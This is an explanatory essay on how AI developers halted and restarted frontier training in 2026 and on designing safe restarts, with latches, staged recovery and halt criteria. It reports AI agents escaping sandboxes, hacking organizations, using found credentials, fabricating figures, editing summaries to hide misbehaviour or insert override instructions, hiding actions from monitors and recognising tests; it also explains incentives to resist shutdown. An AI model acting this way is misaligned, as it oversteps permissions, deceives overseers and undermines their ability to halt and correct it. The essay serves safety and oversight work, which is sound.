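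OpenAI then used teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, to search more aggressively for weaknesses in its research environments. Some capable models therefore kept running during the pause, because the company needed them to test whether the others could safely restart. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to escape isolation. Business Standard reported that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection for purposes such as logging and authentication. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

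In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is narrower than a claim that no route existed, and OpenAI says some of the agents did reach the live internet during the tests. The claim also depends on the monitors working, so it offers little reassurance about a model that can hide from them. Like the tests of Salem's new breaker parts, a search like this can find faults but can't prove that none remain.

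OpenAI resumed training without internet access and said it would keep its frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not describe those safeguards. Restarting in a restricted mode is still more cautious than returning to the earlier arrangements, because it removes some of the danger even if the repairs are incomplete.

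It is less clear what formal argument OpenAI relied on when it restarted training. In its September guidelines, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Training restarted two days after the guidelines appeared. On 23 October, OpenAI said intensive testing by agents was now part of the safety cases it used to decide whether frontier training could proceed, so the restart may have come before this process was fully in place.

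OpenAI gave this public explanation 22 days after training resumed, too late for an outside expert who found a gap in the reasoning to influence the restart, though the expert could still argue for stopping again. OpenAI may have had good reasons to delay the technical details, since other companies used some of the flawed software and needed time to repair it. It could still have said earlier who had approved the restart and on what general grounds.

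The wider investigation was also unfinished when workloads began to resume in the summer. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. The reports don't give the date or severity of each incident, so the number doesn't show that the restarts were unsafe.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

On 22 October, a day before OpenAI's explanation, two AI safety organizations, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, published findings about OpenAI's safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

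OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two organizations said they had not verified the fixes.

This caveat concerns the earlier pilot review, not the October restart, although the two announcements came a day apart. METR and Redwood did not say that they had examined the repairs made before the restart and found them inadequate, but their review does not support the restart either. OpenAI's statement mentions no outside check before training resumed.

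The pilot did show that outsiders with access can find things a company has missed. At Salem, the NRC's questions led the staff back to a printout they already had. METR and Redwood went further and found weaknesses themselves, including one in the monitoring OpenAI relies on to detect an escape. Verifying the repairs would have been a natural next step.

### A release that did not resume

In late September, OpenAI also halted the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. The problem lay in the model itself, and a stronger sandbox would not have solved it because customers would be using the model outside the company's research environments.

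The model was still on hold on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In it, the company said it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Unlike the August post, this one names the bodies involved, but "may" leaves open whether they have to approve anything.

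### Anthropic's halts and its postponed training run

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organizations. Staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. During July and August, the company halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It described these halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most of the work has since resumed.

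In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies across the AI industry should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

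Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. This makes it different from the other halts. The run had not begun, so Anthropic had no failure to explain and no half-finished training to examine. It was more like the delay at the gas plant with the missing gaskets, which put off its startup because the protection wasn't ready.

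Anthropic announced in advance that it would start only when it was itself satisfied, but the press accounts give no specific test that the safeguards have to pass. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up highly restricted computing clusters, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. These figures show a large effort but not how many serious issues remain, which matters more for deciding whether to begin.

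Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait, like a timer that delays reopening the heater's valves, is useful only if someone uses it to check whether it is safe to continue.

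Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price that day, so this is only slight evidence that a company can delay training without losing investors' support.

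METR also had some access to Anthropic, which agreed in October to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI probably accounted for much of the gain. This estimate supports Amodei's concern about speed, but doesn't establish whether the new safeguards are good enough for the January run.

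### Amodei's proposal for blocking a run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) also outlines possible legislation. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

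Such a law would give someone outside the company a say in restarts, which OpenAI and Anthropic authorized themselves throughout 2026. The companies could still stop whenever they wanted. The published summaries concern new models, so it is unclear whether the proposal would also cover a company resuming a run it had halted itself. Under these rules, a regulator could have examined the January run but might have had no part in OpenAI's restart on 1 October.

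Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is why his own company's delay has a planned end and why he prefers conditions on particular models to a general halt.

Two days later, the blogger thezvi responded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supporting mandatory risk assessments but asking who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. A company determined to do the minimum could formally meet the requirement without reducing the risk. The blogger also says that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators (independent experts who work inside the company) the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

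The objection about access seems more serious for restarts. A regulator needs evidence to block a run, and much of it is in the company's own logs, test results and infrastructure. With partial access, the regulator might have to rely on the company's summary, as a senior manager at Salem would have relied on the staff's mistaken account. But even limited access can be worthwhile, because METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI in their pilot review.

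The table compares the halts. "None reported" means that the public accounts mention no outside verification of the safeguards before work resumed.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What kept running | Stated condition for resuming | Who decided | What outsiders verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before July | Unwanted actions in internal use | Staff access to the model | Not stated | Successful tests of the new safeguards | OpenAI | None reported |
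| Tool-using inference, from July | Hugging Face attack | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Customer products and other research | Each workload meets the new controls | OpenAI | None reported |
| RL training, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible capabilities | Latest models for two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | Stronger environments and monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | OpenAI | None reported |
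| Astra workloads, from 7 August | Possible critical cyber capabilities | Work below the stricter security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Move to more secure environments | OpenAI | None reported |
| Frontier models, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | RL training, evaluation and internal inference | Agents testing the containment | Stronger containment | OpenAI | None reported; METR and Redwood's review was separate |
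| GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | Researchers' safety concerns | Planned release | Not stated | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI | Still on hold in November |
| Cyber evaluations and RL, July and August | Probably the three breaches by Claude | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL environments | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Next model, November to January or later | No incident; a higher safety standard | Start of pretraining; general release of new frontier models | Work on safety and security | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic | METR studied the pace of development, not readiness for the run |

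## What resuming a halted AI system safely would require

OpenAI and Anthropic restarted most of the work they halted in 2026 without publishing a test that the restart had to pass. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA briefly addressed restarts in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

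A plant needs more than containment before it restarts. The other requirements can apply to AI systems too, though some are much harder to meet.

### An agent halted mid-task

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in batches of 100. For each batch, the agent copies the records, checks the copies, deletes the originals and emails the customers. After 120 batches, the new database rejects a write. The agent looks for a way around the error, finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to continue. A monitor detects the unauthorized login and stops the agent partway through batch 121.

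The example is invented, but real models have behaved like this. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and used them without permission to look for earnings figures. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

### Keeping the agent stopped

The halt has to stay in force until a person releases it. No AI agent should be able to release it, including any other agents the company may use to manage its computers. Ordinary automation could also undo the halt. Much of the software that runs large computer systems treats a stopped program as a crash and restarts it. Unless engineers prevent this, the software could restart the agent within seconds, like an unlatched trip reopening the heater's fuel valves.

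A suitable latch would keep the record of the halt on a system that no agent can change. Every program able to start an agent would check that record first, and would refuse if the halt was in force or the record was unreadable. Only a person with a physical security key could clear the halt, because an agent might find another password but couldn't touch the key. As with the heater, starting anything after the halt was cleared would need a separate command.

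An agent could still get around the latch by persuading the person who holds the key, so that person needs the original logs, not just the agent's description of what happened. According to ITPro, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misbehavior.

The halt also has to take effect quickly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism at OpenAI that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An agent that sends five emails a second could send another 175 in that time. OpenAI's system also stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily stop a program the model has already started.

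### What the halt leaves behind

The operators at Augusta didn't know what was happening inside their stopped vessel. The company in the example has a similar problem, but it can look in more places. It needs a list of everything the agent started, stored or changed.

| What to look for | In the example | Before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Two helper agents and a copying program | Stop them and confirm on each computer that they have ended |
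| Queued tasks | 300 unsent emails and a job set for midnight | Hold the emails and cancel the job |
| Credentials | An administrator's login, valid for eight more hours | End the session, change the password and issue the agent a narrower login |
| Stored memory | Notes that describe the administrator's password as approved | Save a copy for investigators, then remove the notes |
| Effects outside the agent | 11,700 emails sent, and 60 records in both databases | Check the emails and decide which copy of each record is correct |

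The investigators should copy the evidence before anyone cleans up. At Salem, lubricating the failed parts made it harder to find out why they had failed.

Stored memory is easy to overlook. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents summarize their work as they go and continue from the summary. ITPro describes an unreleased OpenAI model that edited its summaries to include instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. If the company corrected such a model but restarted it from the old summary, the model would receive the same bad instruction again. Memory may also be stored outside the company's systems. In other incidents, agents used a software repository as a message board and shared files through a public website.

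Some effects outside the system are permanent. When OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped its sandbox and posted its results publicly, the company quickly closed the post, but other people in the same programming competition had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite the post, including one from Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that had read it and built on it. This leak seems to have done no harm, but a leaked password or a dangerous method could spread the same way.

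The saved state can also go out of date. If the agent is halted for three days, customers may change their addresses in the old database. If the agent then resumes from its saved plan, it could overwrite the new addresses with old ones.

A stale plan caused the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program checked that its plan for directing network traffic was newer than the last one, but was then delayed for a long time. Meanwhile, a second program applied a newer plan. The first program then overwrote that plan with its old one, which the second program deleted as out of date, removing every network address for a major database service. The first program's check was correct when it ran, but the program didn't repeat it before acting. For the same reason, a resumed agent should reread the database before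 changing anything.

### Finding the cause

The password in the settings file made the unauthorized login possible, but removing it might not remove the cause. The agent may have received instructions to finish no matter what, or the model may tend to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. The company also has to find out why the new database rejected the write, since the agent will run into the same error when it resumes.

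Investigators can distinguish between these explanations by running copies of the agent from a point just before the error, in a sealed test environment with a decoy password. In one set of runs they keep the original instructions, and in another they tell the agent that if it meets an error, it should stop and ask. If the agent uses the decoy in 30 of 200 runs with the original instructions and 28 of 200 with the new ones, the instructions made little difference, and the model is the more likely cause.

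They can then repeat the test after a correction. Even if the agent never uses the decoy in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the company's agents meet 1,000 such barriers a day, they would make about 15 unauthorized logins daily. The test is good evidence that the correction helped, but it doesn't justify removing the monitor.

### When the fault is in the parameters

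If the tendency that led to the halt is in the model's parameters, the latest checkpoint contains it too. The company can go back to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the model, or restrict what it is allowed to do.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps if the tendency appeared late in training. If it appeared suddenly and stayed, the developer could find where it began among 64 checkpoints with six tests, halving the range each time. But the tendency may have grown gradually, for example from 1% of runs to 4% and then 15%, in which case no checkpoint is entirely free of it. The earlier model will probably also be less capable. If the developer resumes training from that checkpoint with the same tasks and scoring, the tendency is likely to return.

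Retraining can change the tendency itself. According to The Indian Express, guidelines that OpenAI published in September recommend adjusting the scoring to penalize models for trying to exploit flaws in their tasks, and not rewarding them for doing so. But the model may learn to pass the tests without losing the tendency. OpenAI therefore also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the scoring software, so that training doesn't teach the model to make its reasoning look good. For the same reason, the company in the example should keep some of its decoy tests out of the retraining.

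OpenAI appears to have chosen a combination of these approaches for GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it withheld in September. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond its task without asking. OpenAI hopes to return to the same base model, in effect an earlier checkpoint, and train it further with reinforcement learning. Customers can keep using the older GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

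Narrowing the agent's scope leaves the tendency in place but limits the harm it can do. The company could let the agent copy records but not delete them, and block it from using any login except its own. This is the fastest change and the easiest to check, because the company can test a login rule directly. It also has the most obvious weakness, since someone will eventually want to restore the agent's full access. For the database job, it seems best to narrow the scope at once and retrain the agent before widening it again. If the agent doesn't need to delete anything, the narrower scope could be permanent.

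### Testing the safeguards before the model runs

A heater's control logic completes the purge before it lights the burner. Similarly, the monitor, the network restrictions and the halt mechanism should all be working before the model produces any output.

Engineers can test the safeguards without running the model, by writing a short program that tries a forbidden login and a connection to an outside address. The system should block both, raise an alarm and stop the program. The test has to use the same settings as the restart, and the engineers should list any disabled safeguards. The model should also be set up to stop if the monitor fails. Otherwise the monitor could crash after passing its test, and the model would keep working without it.

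A scripted test finds only the weaknesses its writers thought of. The Indian Express reports that, to find others, OpenAI recommends attacking the environment with checkpoints from frontier training runs, but only after a safety analysis. The analysis is necessary because the test runs a capable model in an environment that may have weaknesses. A developer can reduce this risk by starting with the scripted test and a weaker model.

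### Restarting without an overload

A sudden return to full load can make the restart fail even when the agent and its safeguards are sound. Computer engineers have studied this problem outside AI, in ordinary online services.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its cause has gone. This often happens because programs retry failed requests. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A brief fault makes every request fail, and each user's program retries three times. Every request now produces four attempts, so the load rises to 3,200 a second. After engineers repair the fault, the service still receives more than three times the load it can handle. It may complete 1,000 requests a second, but none of the answers are useful because they arrive after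 the users' programs have stopped waiting.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a service always recovers once the fault is gone:

safe load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity)

Here retries can multiply the load by four and the overload doesn't reduce capacity, so the safe load is 1,000 / (4 × 1) = 250 requests a second. If the overload also halves capacity, the second factor becomes 2 and the safe load falls to 125. A service might recover at a higher load if some requests succeed, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

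The operators could turn away more than two thirds of the requests until the service recovers. But if they can switch off the retries, the service can handle all 800 requests a second, because its capacity is 1,000. A queue of old requests can also delay recovery. Ten minutes of requests at 800 a second adds up to 480,000, which would take 40 minutes to clear with spare capacity of only 200 a second.

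Huang and colleagues found 22 of these failures at 11 organizations by searching public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers reduced the load to recover from more than half. The sample includes only outages serious enough to publish, so it doesn't show how often restarts fail this way. Brooker (2021) pointed out that control systems specialists already knew such problems well.

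The AWS outage shows how long this part of a recovery can take. Recovery took more than four times as long as finding and repairing the original fault. Engineers restored the database's addresses at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure. The system that starts rented servers then had to renew its connections to a very large number of physical machines. Many connections expired before it finished, so it had to try again, and the queue grew until the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, the engineers limited new requests and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. They began to relax the limits at 11:23 a.m., and full service returned at 1:50 p.m.

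During the same recovery, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready. Some servers repeatedly failed a check, left service, passed the next check and returned, much like a heater whose trip has no latch. This also overloaded the checking system. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers disabled one of its automatic responses, which was sensible because the checks were removing healthy equipment. They restored it at 2:09 p.m., soon after the servers had recovered.

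An AI developer could overload its monitors in the same way by resuming thousands of agents at once. If a monitor reviews actions more slowly than the agents take them, its alarms will come later and later, even though every part of it works. The developer should restart agents no faster than the monitors can review their actions, and discard old tasks instead of running them all at once.

Many services use software called a circuit breaker to limit the load automatically. After repeated failures, it blocks all requests for a set time, then admits a few as a trial. It lets normal traffic return if they succeed and blocks everything again if they fail. This works well for overloads, which affect almost every request. It would be a poor way to resume the database agent, because a model that misbehaves in one task in 100 has a 95% chance of completing five trial tasks without a problem.

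### Returning the agent's abilities in stages

The agent should regain its abilities in stages, with hold points where it waits for someone to approve the next stage. The company also needs abort criteria, which are conditions for halting the agent again.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read records and propose changes | A person finds no serious error in 100 proposals |
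| 2 | Work on a copy of the databases | It stops and asks at every deliberate error |
| 3 | Copy one real batch, with approval for each write | All 100 records match |
| 4 | Copy ten batches under monitoring | The monitor keeps up and finds no violation |
| 5 | Finish the job without permission to delete | A person checks the result, then deletes the originals |

At any stage, the company would halt the agent again if it used a login it hadn't been given, contacted an address outside the two databases, or got more than ten seconds ahead of the monitor. The company should write these limits down before the restart, because people will be tempted to excuse a small violation when the job is nearly done.

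The deliberate errors in the second stage are essential. The agent completed 120 batches properly before it met a barrier, so ten more uneventful batches would show little about what it does when something goes wrong. Long tasks also need their own stage, because some failures appear only after hours of work.

OpenAI's own stages are broader. During training, when OpenAI says a model's alignment is less certain, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment as the model gets wider access. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before broader internal use. This order suggests that a model halted for ignoring its instructions should return to the research stage, even if it was already in use elsewhere.

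### Deciding on the restart

The manager of the database project wants the records moved, so someone else should authorize the restart. For a small job like this, that could be a security engineer who doesn't report to the manager. For a frontier training run, where a mistake could affect people outside the company, the person authorizing the restart should also be from outside the company.

The criteria should exist before the incident. In the example, the reviewer could require that:

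- the logs give the time of the unauthorized login and the time each process ended;
- a named person has dealt with every item in the inventory;
- the agent has used the decoy password in none of 200 new runs;
- the scripted test has set off the alarm and the halt;
- nobody has left a safeguard disabled.

The reviewer can check most of these against original records without being an expert on the model. The limit of zero in 200 is more arbitrary and depends on how much harm an unauthorized login could do and whether the monitor would catch it.

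OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post dated 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The word "continuing" means the requirement would cover a resumed run as well as a new one. OpenAI admits it will be difficult to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

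A safety case made before a halt may no longer apply afterwards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat a safety case as specific to one system and context, so a company that changes the agent's tools or retrains the model needs to revise its safety case. An approval should also expire after a set time.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross shared capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer could use the same criterion to decide whether to restart a halted system. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not specify how the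 limits would be enforced.

### Safe limits without physics

Natural gas needs to make up about 5% of the air before it can burn, and that threshold is the same for every operator. No comparable measurement marks the point at which an AI model becomes unsafe to run.

OpenAI's proposal would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't establish how much capability is dangerous with a particular set of safeguards.

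Ordinary computer services are closer to the plant in this respect. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing theory and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable to a lasting overload. Engineers can calculate such a limit because they know how requests and capacity behave. Nobody has an equally good theory of when a model will use a password it finds, so an AI developer has to set limits from experience and judgment, leave a wide margin, and tighten them when a new incident shows they were wrong.

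### A model may recognize a test

A model may detect signs of a test, such as a suspiciously convenient password, and behave better than it would in real work, whereas a shutoff valve closes the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

This can make the earlier statistics much too optimistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehavior in only 0.5% of tests. At that recognition rate, 200 clean runs would rule out only real rates above about 15%, rather than above 1.5%.

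OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognize tests and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express. This seems right, but a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual work, as OpenAI did for its long-horizon model. They should still trust a good test result less than a safeguard that works however the model behaves, such as running it without a network connection.

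### Stopping every copy

Unlike tripping a heater, halting an AI agent stops only one running copy, and thousands of others may be running from the same parameters. If the fault is in the parameters, the company has to decide whether to halt every copy, including those that have shown no problem. For the database agent, it might first restrict every copy's logins and halt only the copies doing similar work.

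Copying also helps investigators, who can run the decoy test hundreds of times without touching the original agent or its database. Engineers can't repeat a heater explosion that way to find its cause, so the comparison with a plant makes diagnosing an AI system look harder than it is. The comparison also makes containment look easier than it is, because a stolen checkpoint could run on computers the company doesn't control, where its halt would have no effect.

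### How stopping can affect a learner

A heater doesn't change its behavior because it has tripped before. A system that learns from rewards might.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward, but people have to stop the robot and bring it in when it rains. Suppose carrying earns 10 points a day and sorting earns 6. If rain interrupts the robot on half its days outside and it earns nothing on those days, carrying averages 5 points a day. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

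Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it learns the behavior that would be best without interruptions, even when people interrupt it often. They proved that some learning methods have this property under certain conditions. One method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so an interruption that forces a different action doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change to the method corrects this.

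The proofs don't directly cover the training of today's large models, which often learn from complete attempts at a task. When a monitor stops an attempt, the training software has to either score the attempt or leave it out. A low score could teach the model not to use forbidden passwords, as intended, but it could also teach the model to avoid detection. It seems safer to leave halted attempts out of ordinary scoring and correct the behavior with separate examples. A model whose parameters stay fixed during use doesn't learn from a halt immediately, but it may if the developer later trains it on records of that work.

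*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a system would have reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. The robot has the same goal as the person but is uncertain whether the action is good.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, it gains 10 when the action is good and avoids the loss when it's bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

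The robot gains less by waiting if the person makes mistakes. With these numbers, it does better by acting alone once the person is wrong more than 46% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it does better by acting alone even when the person is wrong just 2% of the time. In this model, an overconfident robot has little reason to accept a halt, and even less if the reviewer is careless.

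The result depends on the robot sharing the person's goals, which developers can't yet guarantee, so the company shouldn't rely on it in place of a latch. But it supports training models to be uncertain about what people want, and it is another reason to make the review before a restart accurate instead of treating it as a formality.

### How much of the latch can be checked today

The three formulas for a latched trip combine four terms: trip, halted, reset and start. Engineers can currently check part of each term for an AI system, but each also depends on something they can't fully check.

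| Term | What engineers can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Whether and when the monitor sent a stop signal | Whether the monitor missed a violation |
| Halted | Whether known processes have ended and their logins no longer work | Whether other copies or programs are still running |
| Reset | Whether someone used the security key after the trip signal cleared | Whether that person understood the evidence |
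| Start | Whether a separate command came after the reset | Whether the restart was justified |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious check, which would combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, an exact statement of which effects are acceptable, and software that proves the system will stay within those limits. The proof would be only as reliable as the model. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that developers should aim instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

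A narrower proof looks practical today. The software that records the halt and accepts the reset can have just a few states, so engineers could check the three formulas against every path through it. They would not need to predict what the model will do, as long as it can't change that software. The proof would cover every agent that needs the software's permission to start, but not a copy that reached a computer outside the company before the halt.
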